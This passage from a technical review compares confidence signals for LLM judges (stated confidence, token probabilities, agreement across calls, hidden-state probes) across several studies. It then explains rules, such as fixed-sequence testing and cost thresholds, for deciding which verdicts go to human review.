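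Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. It also had the lowest ECE on every dataset, for both small and large models. The ranking results are much closer. The table gives the average AUROC for three small models (up to 20 billion parameters) and four large ones (70 billion or more). Coverage at 10% risk is the share of verdicts a system could accept while keeping their error rate to 10%.

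| Models and dataset | AUROC: stated | AUROC: token | AUROC: agreement | Coverage: stated | Coverage: token | Coverage: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, RiceChem | 0.593 | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Small, SciEntsBank | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.561 | 9.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Small, Beetle | 0.570 | 0.557 | 0.571 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Large, RiceChem | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.563 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
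| Large, SciEntsBank | 0.639 | 0.657 | 0.550 | 31.0% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| Large, Beetle | 0.635 | 0.618 | 0.539 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Averaged over all seven models and three datasets, these figures give an AUROC of 0.609 for stated confidence, 0.608 for token probability and 0.559 for agreement. Stated confidence was therefore clearly the best calibrated signal, but it ranked judgments no better than token probability did. The paper's paired significance tests cover ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

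For the large models, token probability had the higher AUROC on RiceChem and SciEntsBank, yet stated confidence gave more coverage at 10% risk on both. These results are compatible because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while this coverage figure depends on the top of it. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 verdicts, 250 of them wrong, and each of two signals sorts them into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group:

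| | Signal E | Signal F |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence group | 300 verdicts, 27 wrong | 800 verdicts, 140 wrong |
| Low-confidence group | 700 verdicts, 223 wrong | 200 verdicts, 110 wrong |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 30% | 0% |
| Errors found in 200 reviews | about 64 | 110 |

Signal E identifies a fairly safe group of verdicts to accept automatically. Signal F never gets the error rate of accepted verdicts down to 10%, but it gives many of the wrong verdicts its lowest scores. A team that can check only a fifth of the verdicts would find far more errors with signal F. The coverage advantage of stated confidence therefore matters to a team that must meet an error limit, but it doesn't show which signal would be better for a team that can review only a few verdicts.

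Averaging over models may add to the contrast. Coverage at 10% risk can fall from high to zero when the error rate among a model's most confident verdicts rises from 9% to 11%, whereas AUROC doesn't change abruptly at a threshold. Four models with coverages of 80%, 15%, 15% and 14%, for example, would average 31%, so one good model could account for most of the SciEntsBank figure.

### How the scale and the vote count affect these results

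The judges stated their confidence as a whole number $c$ from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted it to $(c-1)/9$, so a 10 becomes 1, a 9 becomes 0.889 and a 1 becomes 0. Dividing by 10 instead would raise each confidence by $(10-c)/90$, which is only 0.011 for a 9.

The scale's starting point matters more. Agreement on a yes-or-no verdict can't fall below one half, while the converted confidence can fall to zero. Spreading the ten numbers over 0.5 to 1 instead would turn a 9 into 0.944 and leave AUROC unchanged. The average accuracy was about 74%, so if confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, an ECE of 0.166 implies a mean confidence of about 0.91, or an average answer slightly above 9. On the narrower scale, the mean would rise to about 0.95 and the ECE to about 0.21, close to the 0.229 for agreement. Much of stated confidence's lead in ECE may therefore come from the conversion formula.

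Agreement ranked errors poorly because the five calls seldom disagreed. All five returned the same verdict in 89.5% of cases, four agreed in 6.1%, and three agreed in 4.5%. The average confidence was therefore 0.97, but the majority verdict was right only about 74% of the time. This gap of 0.23 accounts for essentially all of the ECE.

Reviewers using this signal would see the split votes first, about 10.5% of the verdicts. Judging from the average AUROC, those would contain roughly a fifth of the errors. The other errors would be mixed with correct verdicts in one large tied group whose error rate was well above 10%, which explains the near-zero coverage. A higher temperature than the 0.6 to 0.7 the judges used would probably have produced more disagreement, though not necessarily on the wrong verdicts.

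None of the three signals is ready to use as a probability here. The paper reports 18 average Brier scores, one for each combination of signal, dataset and model size group, and all are worse than the score from always using the judge's accuracy as its confidence. In two of the six combinations of dataset and size group, the signal with the best Brier score is not the one with the best ECE. For small models on SciEntsBank, stated confidence had the best ECE (0.208) but the worst Brier score (0.255, against 0.227 for token probability).

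### JEV and recent frontier judges

Li and colleagues found the strongest error detection in these comparisons in their September 2026 study of JEV, the commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text. They gave the same items to JEV and 14 other LLM judges. The other judges had to write a probability for each label alongside the verdict, so their confidence is stated. HaluEval, the largest of the three datasets, contains 3,000 answers to check against supplied evidence.

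| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | AUROC: RewardBench | AUROC: JudgeBench | AUROC: HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (label probabilities) | 78.6% | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.827 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.831 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 0.873 | 0.912 | 0.778 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 0.698 | 0.599 | 0.778 |
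| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 0.628 | 0.538 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.9% | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.491 |

JEV and GPT-6 Astra are different models with different errors, so comparing them can't show whether label probabilities or stated probabilities are the better signal. Stated confidence can still rank errors well. GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.907 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.550 for GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval.

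Stated confidence still worked badly for several of the judges. On HaluEval, GPT-4.1 mini had an AUROC of 0.466, which is worse than chance, while JEV had an AUROC of 0.827, even though both had an ECE of 0.07.

Qwen3.8-27B provides the nearest thing to a comparison of the two signals within one model. The probabilities it stated after brief reasoning had AUROCs of 0.840 on RewardBench, 0.607 on JudgeBench and 0.803 on HaluEval. The probabilities it assigned to the labels had an AUROC of 0.729 over all three datasets together. An open judge called simple-jev, built by tuning this model to return decisions, reached 0.827. The tuning seems to have improved the label probabilities as a signal, although it also changed the verdicts. The stated and label probabilities are harder to compare, because pooling datasets changes AUROC and only the stated probabilities followed reasoning.

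Averaging each judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses greatly improved the signal for some judges. On the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs together, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.631 to 0.775 for GPT-4.1 mini. It hardly changed for JEV (0.863 to 0.858) or GPT-6 Astra (0.896 to 0.894). This difference is consistent with how confident the judges were in the verdicts they reversed when the order changed. More than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals came on pairs where its first confidence was at least 0.9, compared with 3 of JEV's 95 reversals and none of GPT-6 Astra's 23. A second call in the other order thus helps most with a judge that reverses verdicts it first gave with high confidence.

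### Errors made with high confidence

A system that accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 will miss any errors among those verdicts. The share of errors missed this way differs greatly between JEV and GPT-6 Astra, as does the number of verdicts with a confidence below 0.9. Some of the figures below are calculated from the reported accuracy and error counts.

| Dataset | JEV: errors at 0.9 or above | GPT-6 Astra: errors at 0.9 or above | JEV: verdicts below 0.9 | GPT-6 Astra: verdicts below 0.9 |
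|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 21% | 41% | 23% | about 12% |
| JudgeBench | 12% | 25% | 61% | about 14% |
| HaluEval | 45% | 85% | 17% | 4% |

Li and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that JEV is not unusually prone to confident mistakes. JEV does make a smaller share of its errors above 0.9, but partly because it places fewer verdicts there. On JudgeBench, reviewing everything below 0.9 would find 88% of JEV's errors but require checking 61% of its verdicts. The same rule would find 75% of GPT-6 Astra's errors by checking about 14% of its verdicts, so the two judges need very different amounts of review at the same cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than either, making 53% of its RewardBench errors and 68% of its JudgeBench errors at 0.9 or above.

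Wrong reference labels distort the figures for HaluEval. A human adjudicator checked disputed items in a subset of 240 answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. JEV and GPT-6 Astra had both disagreed with the supplied labels on the same 26 answers, and the adjudicator agreed with the judges on 24 of them. With the labels corrected, JEV had 10 errors instead of 30, and GPT-6 Astra had 4 instead of 32.

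Correcting the labels also reversed which judge was better calibrated. With the supplied labels, JEV had the better Brier score (0.176 against 0.245) and ECE (0.070 against 0.123). With the corrected labels, GPT-6 Astra had the better Brier score (0.032 against 0.062) and ECE (0.010 against 0.017). A wrong label worsens a judge's scores more when the judge was more confident in the right verdict, so noisy labels make the more confident judge look worse calibrated than it is. The adjudicator checked mainly disputed items, so the corrected figures show how sensitive the results are to label errors but are not a clean benchmark.

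### Polished wrong answers and claims without evidence

JEV's confidence was a weaker guide to errors when the worse answer looked better. RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for testing judges, presents each right and wrong answer in three styles, from concise text to detailed text with formatting, so Li and colleagues could change the style while keeping the content roughly constant. The table gives AUROC, with the verdict for each order of presentation counted separately.

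| Pairs | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer more elaborate | 0.868 | 0.869 |
| Same style | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | 0.750 | 0.855 |

Averaging the two orders raised JEV's last figure only to 0.764. Among pairs with an average confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the wrong answer was. GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence barely weakened as a signal on the same pairs, so style can make one judge's confidence less reliable with little effect on another's.

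On a different test set of pairs where the correct choice depended on explicit formatting instructions, JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 on pairs about knowledge, mathematics, science and code.

The signals were about as good as chance at finding the judges' errors when the judges had to spot false claims in general prose without reference text. On 200 responses, half of which human annotators had marked as containing hallucinations, JEV was right 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%. Their AUROCs were 0.498, 0.482 and 0.510, even though their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. On summaries that came with their source documents, JEV's AUROC was 0.689 and GPT-5.4's was 0.722, while GPT-4.1 mini's remained below 0.5. The two samples also differ in content and in who labeled them, so the missing reference text may not explain all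 of the difference in AUROC.

### Reading confidence from the judge's internal state

A developer who runs an open-weight judge has a further option. While a model generates text, it represents the text so far as vectors of numbers known as hidden states. *Calibrating LLM Judges*, a December 2025 study from Meta, trains a linear probe on the hidden state $h$ at the last token:

$$c = w \cdot h + b$$

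Training on labelled verdicts sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the Brier score, so that $c$ estimates the chance that the verdict is right. Training doesn't change the judge. The judge reasons, writes its uncertainty and gives a verdict, and the probe can use all of that in a single pass.

The researchers trained the probes on pairs from PPE, a collection of human preferences and of answers with checkable results, and tested them on unfamiliar data from JudgeBench and RewardBench. They compared the probes with stated confidence and with agreement across ten calls. The table gives ECE for two of the judges, with agreement measured as the share of calls that returned the majority verdict.

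| Judge and dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest ECE for all six of the study's dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. On RewardBench, it had the highest ECE for five of the six. The researchers attribute this to RewardBench being easier. Judges are right more often on it, so a probe trained on harder pairs gives confidences that are too low, while the judges' stated confidences, which tend to be too high, happen to be close to their actual accuracy. The researchers argue that erring toward low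 confidence is desirable where mistakes have serious consequences.

These results concern calibration, and the main comparison reports no AUROC. The researchers warn that a well-calibrated signal does not necessarily separate right verdicts from wrong ones well. They report that the probe's most confident verdicts were more accurate than those of stated confidence, but the probe gave high confidence to fewer verdicts. A fair comparison would accept the same number of verdicts under each signal.

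The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled verdicts, whereas the baselines used raw scores. Fitting a curve to stated confidence with the same labels would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the hidden states rather than the labels. The main tables also lack a token-probability baseline. The probe is promising for a review queue but unproven.

### Short answers graded after calibration

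The ranking of the signals changed again when researchers calibrated each one first. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-20b to mark 4,562 responses from SciEntsBank as correct or incorrect, and the model was right 70.4% of the time. They set aside 10% of the responses to fit a logistic curve for each signal, a method known as Platt scaling.

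| Signal | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across calls | 0.029 | 0.186 |
| Stated confidence | 0.051 | 0.194 |
| Token probability | 0.096 | 0.218 |
| All signals combined | 0.066 | 0.172 |
| All signals plus disagreement among similar responses | 0.044 | 0.138 |

Agreement ranked first among the single signals here, but Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that stated confidence had the lower ECE on the same dataset, using small models that included gpt-oss-20b. The fitted curve is a likely reason for the difference. Raw agreement is much too high, which inflates its ECE, but fitting a curve can correct this. The studies also used different prompts and sampling temperatures, which may also contribute to the difference.

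Before fitting the curves, Cong and colleagues converted every confidence into a probability that the student's response was correct. A "correct" verdict with confidence 0.95 stayed at 0.95, and an "incorrect" verdict with confidence 0.95 became 0.05. An AUROC computed from these values against the human labels measures how well the judge grades, not how well its confidence separates right grades from wrong ones, so the paper's AUROCs may not be comparable with those of the other studies.

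The conversion does not change the Brier score. For an "incorrect" verdict, replacing the confidence $c$ with $1-c$ and scoring it against the student's label gives the same squared error as scoring $c$ against whether the verdict was right. Giving every verdict a confidence of 0.704, the judge's accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.208. Agreement and stated confidence scored lower, which is better, but token probability did not.

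Cong and colleagues attribute token probability's poor result to the model having already committed to a decision when it produces the label. This does happen with judges that reason first, but the paper's formula takes each label's probability directly after the prompt, without any reasoning. If gpt-oss-20b reasoned before giving its verdict, as it normally does, the probability reflected a quick judgment and the verdict came from a slower one, so the two could easily disagree.

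The best result came from adding information about the responses. The researchers grouped responses with similar wording and measured how mixed the human labels were in each group. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combined this measure with the three signals and the length of the response. Accuracy was about 90% on the responses that remained after rejecting the 40% with the lowest confidence. If this figure measures the judge's original grades, the rejected 40% contained about four-fifths of the judge's errors. The method needs labelled responses to similar questions, which may be available in a school but not for a new application.

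### The results side by side

Each cell gives AUROC followed by ECE. A dash marks a missing or unsuitable figure.

| Study, judge and data | Token or label probability | Stated confidence | Several calls | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.642 / 0.217 | 0.550 / 0.215 | 0.723 / 0.095 | – |
| The same, TL;DR | 0.731 / 0.196 | 0.548 / 0.194 | 0.755 / 0.039 | – |
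| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, mean of seven models, three grading datasets | 0.608 / 0.235 | 0.609 / 0.166 | 0.559 / 0.229 | – |
| Li and colleagues, JEV, RewardBench | 0.875 / 0.01 | – | – | – |
| The same, JudgeBench | 0.745 / 0.03 | – | – | – |
| The same, HaluEval | 0.827 / 0.07 | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, RewardBench | – | 0.894 / 0.03 | – | – |
| The same, JudgeBench | – | 0.907 / 0.02 | – | – |
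| The same, HaluEval | – | 0.831 / 0.10 | – | – |
| *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Llama 70B, JudgeBench | – | – / 0.145 | – / 0.224 | – / 0.077 |
| Cong and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, SciEntsBank, after calibration | – / 0.096 | – / 0.051 | – / 0.029 | – |

Comparing values within a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because the judge, the data and the error rate all change from row to row. "Several calls" means Simulated Annotators in the first two rows and agreement across calls to one judge in the other rows.

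### Why the studies disagree

The choice of metric explains part of the conflict, as comparisons of several metrics on the same verdicts show directly. GPT-4-turbo's two basic signals had equal ECE and unequal AUROC, and the seven grading models showed the reverse. A paper that recommends stated confidence for its calibration and one that recommends token probability for its ranking may both be right about their own data. Whether the signals were calibrated first also matters, but no study in the table compares different signals both before and after calibration. Li and colleagues report both stages only for JEV's label probabilities. Temperature scaling improved their fit on HaluEval and worsened it on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

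Reasoning before the verdict plausibly explains much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Jung and colleagues used a formula in which the judge's probability depends only on the prompt, without reasoning, and found that token probability ranked errors better than stated confidence. JEV's label probabilities also ranked errors well and come without written reasoning. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that reasoning made token probability a weaker signal but hardly affected stated confidence. Welch and colleagues restored most of the lost signal by blanking out the answer in the reasoning.

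Those two experiments tested the mechanism on classification and question answering. None of the studies in the table ran one judge with and without reasoning and compared both signals in both conditions. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested a "thinking" and an "instruct" version of Qwen3-Next-80B, which would suit this comparison. The highest AUROC in their study, 0.728, came from the instruct version's token probability on SciEntsBank, which fits the explanation. Their main tables average the two versions together with other models, so separate results for the pair would be useful.

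Signals from a stronger judge are often better at finding its errors, but the improvement depends on the signal. In the grading study, average AUROC rose from 0.566 for small models to 0.640 for large ones with token probability and from 0.584 to 0.629 with stated confidence, but fell from 0.569 to 0.551 with agreement. Token probability's larger gain may be why it trailed stated confidence on all three datasets for small models but led on two of the three for large ones. Both groups draw on the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, but some versions differ and only the large group includes a Qwen model without extended reasoning, so size is not the only difference.

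A more accurate judge can have less useful confidence. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than JEV (87.4% against 78.6%), but its AUROC was lower (0.631 against 0.745). Hsiao attributes the disagreement between older and newer papers to the generation of the model, and the rise in JudgeBench AUROC from 0.599 for GPT-4.1 to 0.864 for GPT-5.2 is consistent with that. But GPT-5.2 also reasoned before answering and GPT-4.1 did not, so the rise could come from the reasoning, the newer training or both. Hsiao's comparison of the two signals measured agreement with human ratings, not error detection.

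The evidence on output format is weaker. Judges stated confidence as a number from 1 to 10, a single probability, or a probability for every label, but the model and task changed along with the format. Even within *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the Llama judges named the better response while the Qwen judges scored each response separately. On human preference pairs, agreement was much better calibrated than stated confidence for Qwen 32B (0.065 against 0.194) but much worse for Llama 70B (0.223 against 0.121). Either the model or the format could explain this difference.

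Li and colleagues varied the format only for JEV. They posed each of 48 binary questions as a choice between labels, as a yes-or-no question and as a two-level score. The first two formats gave probabilities that differed by 0.055 on average, and one close decision changed. A cutoff chosen for one format may therefore accept different verdicts under another. They did not measure whether one format ranks errors better.

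After the metric, the task is the explanation for differing results with the clearest experimental support. In the RM-Bench test, JEV's AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.750 when the style of the answers changed but the judge, prompts and signal stayed the same. The difference was even larger in *VERDI*, where one judge's token probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones on news summaries, but lower for wrong verdicts on a company's own data. A published AUROC may therefore be a poor guide to how well a signal will work on another team's verdicts, even with the same model.

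## Turning a confidence score into a rule for human review

A confidence score does not decide which verdicts people review. A rule does that, and different rules need different things from the score.

| Rule | Verdicts sent to review | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The least confident ones, until the reviewers run out of time | A good ranking |
| Cost | Those whose expected cost of error is higher than the cost of a review | Calibrated probabilities |
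| Target error rate | Those below a threshold that keeps errors among the rest under a set rate | Labelled items from the same workload |

All three rules send the verdicts with the lowest confidence to human review. These are not always the verdicts where review helps most, and the rules miss errors that the judge makes with high confidence.

### Spending a fixed budget

A team that can review 500 verdicts reviews the 500 least confident, so only the ranking of the scores matters. When verdicts arrive continuously, the team needs a cutoff, but it can still set one without labels. If it can review 10% of verdicts, the cutoff is the score that 10% of last week's verdicts fell below. If this week's items are harder, more verdicts will fall below the cutoff than the team can review, so it has to keep updating the cutoff.

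This rule controls only the workload. With a 10% review budget, errors could remain in 1% of the accepted verdicts or in 15%, and an uncalibrated score isn't enough to tell which.

### Weighing a review against an error

Let $p$ be the chance that a verdict is right, $L$ the cost of accepting a wrong verdict and $r$ the cost of a review. Accepting the verdict costs $(1-p)L$ on average. If a review always corrects the error, the team should escalate when

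$$(1-p)L > r \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

If a review costs $r = \$2$ and an error costs $L = \$20$, the threshold is 0.90. But reviewers also make mistakes. If a share $e$ of reviewed items still ends up wrong, a review costs $r + eL$ in total and the threshold falls to $1 - r/L - e$, which is 0.85 when $e = 0.05$.

Signals A and B from the first section, each covering 1,000 verdicts with 200 wrong, show why this rule needs calibration. Signal A is 0.80 for every verdict, so the rule sends all 1,000 to review, which costs $2,000. Signal B ranks the verdicts perfectly but never falls below 0.97, so the rule sends none to review and the errors cost $4,000. After recalibration on labelled items, signal B would send only the 200 wrong verdicts to review, for $400.

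Some errors also cost more than others. If an error would cost $100, a verdict with a confidence of 0.95 has an expected cost of $5, which is more than the $4 for a verdict with a confidence of 0.80 and a $20 error. When error costs differ, a team with a fixed budget should rank verdicts by expected cost, which also requires calibrated probabilities.

### Combining several signals in one predictor

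The probability $p$ can combine several signals. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation, where a model decides whether a text or video breaks a policy. They used measures of the verdict's token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model had answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. They trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small, on labelled verdicts to predict from these inputs whether each verdict was right.

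On English texts, the combined predictor had a higher AUROC than the best single token measure for all seven models tested. The gain was large for GPT-4o-mini (from 0.836 to 0.935) and negligible for GPT-4o (from 0.905 to 0.906). On short videos in 12 languages, the combined predictor had a higher AUROC for only three of nine models, and it did clearly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.683 against 0.752). This may be partly because the video data had only about 800 training examples, compared with about 3,500 for the texts.

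The gain for GPT-4o-mini would matter in practice. The test had about 900 verdicts on texts, 150 of them wrong. The combined predictor escalated 148 verdicts, and the reported F1 scores imply about 105 of them were errors. A rule using only the largest token probability escalated 339 verdicts and caught about 119 errors, so people would have to review more than twice as many verdicts to catch about 14 more errors.

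The paper's dollar figures overstate the savings. The paper reports that the cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $127 when the system trusted every verdict to $38 with the combined predictor. At $127 for 150 errors, each error costs about 85 cents. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that, or 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The discrepancy arises because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving the error out of the cost of missed errors and then by subtracting its cost again. Counting it once gives a total of about $118, a saving of 7%. Calculated the same way, the token-probability rule would cost about $210, far more than reviewing nothing.

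At this cost, a review is worthwhile only if the verdict has at least a 64% chance of being wrong, and few verdicts are that doubtful. The paper also reports that leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%. This suggests that stated confidence adds information beyond token probabilities, although the figures come from the same formula.

### Testing thresholds against a target error rate

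Suppose a team wants at most 5% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong. It needs labelled items to find out which confidence threshold meets that target. The scores may be miscalibrated, so more than 5% of the verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.95 could be wrong.

Jung and colleagues do this with a procedure called fixed-sequence testing. The team chooses a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and an accepted chance of failure $\delta$, labels a sample of items, and writes down a list of thresholds from high to low. Starting with the highest, it counts the $n$ labelled items whose confidence reaches the threshold, and the $k$ items among them on which the judge is wrong. The observed error rate $k/n$ could be low by luck, so the test uses an upper bound:

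$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\bigl\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\bigr\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors among $n$ independent verdicts that each have a probability $R$ of being wrong. The bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, is still at least $\delta$. If the bound is no higher than $\alpha$, the threshold passes and the team tests the next one down. The team stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed.

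If there are no errors among the $n$ items, the bound simplifies to $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, or 90% assurance, showing that the error rate is under 5% takes 45 accepted items with no errors, 77 with one error, or 105 with two.

The table shows the test on 500 invented items, with a target of 10% and 90% assurance.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
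|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | 7.7% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 240 | 17 | 7.1% | 9.7% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 320 | 29 | 9.1% | 11.5% | Fail |

The team would use a threshold of 0.90, which accepts 48% of the items and sends the other 52% to human review. At 0.85, the observed error rate is still under 10%, but 320 items are too few to show that the true error rate is also under 10%.

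The fixed order guards against choosing a threshold that passed by chance, which could easily happen if the team tried 100 thresholds and kept the lowest that passed. With the fixed order, the team can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold on its list passes the test, and the probability of that is at most $\delta$.

When several judges are used in sequence, Jung and colleagues run the test once for each judge, using only the labelled items that earlier judges were too unsure to decide. With three judges, each test gets a third of $\delta$, so that the chance of any failure stays within $\delta$. Each test is therefore stricter, and showing an error rate under 5% takes 67 error-free items per judge instead of 45.

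### What the test achieved

On TL;DR, the dataset of summary comparisons, Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in that order, with 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement with the human majority. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system accepted 55.7% of verdicts on average and met the target in 90.8% of runs, which is consistent with $\delta = 0.1$.

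Simpler methods missed the target much more often. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts at a confidence of 0.90 or more, as if its scores were calibrated, gave 89.6% coverage but met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Setting GPT-4-turbo's threshold by the observed error rate, without an upper bound, gave 57.7% coverage and met the target in 47.5% of runs. The upper bound therefore seems to reduce coverage only slightly, although the judges also differ in that comparison.

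People still have to review the remaining 44.3% of items. In the earlier example of a million pairs at one minute each, that would take one person almost four years of full-time work, compared with more than eight to review every pair. The procedure fixes the error rate, and the workload depends on that rate, so a team that also has a fixed budget may be unable to meet both limits with its current judge.

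The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this on Chatbot Arena, using replies from different chatbots in the labelled sample and the test data. The system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This change was mild because the users and the kinds of question stayed the same. A new rubric, a new language or an updated judge model could change the error rate much more. After any of these changes, the team would need to label new items and run the test again.

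The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted verdicts. An accepted set that is 90% right overall could be 97% right on easy questions and 70% right on medical ones. A team that cares about the medical questions has to test them separately, with enough labelled medical examples.

### Three later methods

*SCOPE*, which appeared at ICML 2026, uses a more lenient condition. With $n$ accepted labelled items and $k$ errors among them, a threshold qualifies if

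$$n\alpha - k \ge 1$$

and the method takes the qualifying threshold that accepts the most items. In the invented example, the threshold of 0.85 gives $320 \times 0.1 - 29 = 3$ and qualifies, so the system would accept at least 64% of the items instead of 48%.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, because *SCOPE* aims to keep the error rate within $\alpha$ on average over labelled samples, whereas fixed-sequence testing limits the share of those samples that lead to a bad threshold. In *SCOPE*'s tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. With an average so close to the limit, many individual runs probably exceeded it.

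Even the average guarantee can't hold for every signal, although the paper's theorem assumes only that labelled and new items are exchangeable. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of items, its uncertainty score is unrelated to its errors, and the target error rate is 10%. In about 3% of labelled samples, the ten least uncertain items will all be right by luck, which is enough for a threshold to qualify. Whenever the system then accepts new verdicts, 30% of them are wrong, so the average error rate over accepted verdicts is also 30%. Fixed-sequence testing allows for such unlucky samples through $\delta$. The averages in the *SCOPE* experiments came out as intended because the signals did separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

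The results also show that a strict target can sharply reduce coverage. With Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, coverage was 79.0% at a 15% target, 54.3% at 10% and only 7.2% at 5%. Across judges and datasets, coverage at the 10% target ranged from 24.6% to 98.3%. The highest figure was for a judge that was right on 89.4% of all items, so meeting the target meant leaving out very few.

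*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, ICML 2026) keeps the fixed-sequence test but replaces the confidence signal. It feeds the verdict probabilities from different prompts into a small neural network, rather than averaging them as Simulated Annotators does. The network trains on pairs of verdicts, one right and one wrong, and learns to score the right one higher by a margin that changes during training.

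This raised AUROC for every judge and dataset reported, for example from 0.616 to 0.705 for Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval. But it needs about 3,000 extra labelled examples per dataset. It also uses every subset of each annotator's examples as a separate prompt. By the paper's definition, five annotators with five examples each require 155 prompts per item, compared with five for Simulated Annotators.

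If the list of thresholds is fixed in advance, the fixed-sequence guarantee holds even when the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. An uneven signal mainly reduces coverage, because the test stops at the first failure even if lower thresholds would have passed. Jin and colleagues argue instead that the guarantee depends on a steady rise, and that this condition often fails in practice.

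Their own tests do show many failures. With an 85% agreement target and $\delta = 0.1$, the system met the target in 37.0% to 90.8% of runs when it used Simulated Annotators and in 42.8% to 94.8% when it used the learned signal, depending on the dataset and judges. With each signal, it met the target in at least 90% of runs in only two of the eight settings. Poor ranking alone can't explain this. With token probability on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the system accepted 58.6% of verdicts and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. On random splits of one dataset, a threshold that passes the test on the labelled part can't fail on the rest every time. The labelled and test items probably differed in some way, or the threshold test did not run as described.

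*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, from August 2026, describes a system that accepts the judge's first verdict if its uncertainty is at most $t_1$. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and gives a second verdict, which the system accepts if its uncertainty is at most $t_2$. At a 20% error target, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of TriviaQA items without a search. Searching makes sense when the judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, but it won't help the judge decide which of two poems is better.

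The method applies the same binomial bound to errors from both steps together. The bound is valid for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance. But the main version searches all pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most items, so a pair can again pass by luck. The paper therefore also reports a version that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With 500 distinct values for each threshold, there are 250,000 pairs, and showing an error rate under 5% at 90% assurance would take 288 error-free items instead of 45. Limiting the search in advance to ten values for each threshold would reduce this to 135.

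### Escalating to a stronger judge

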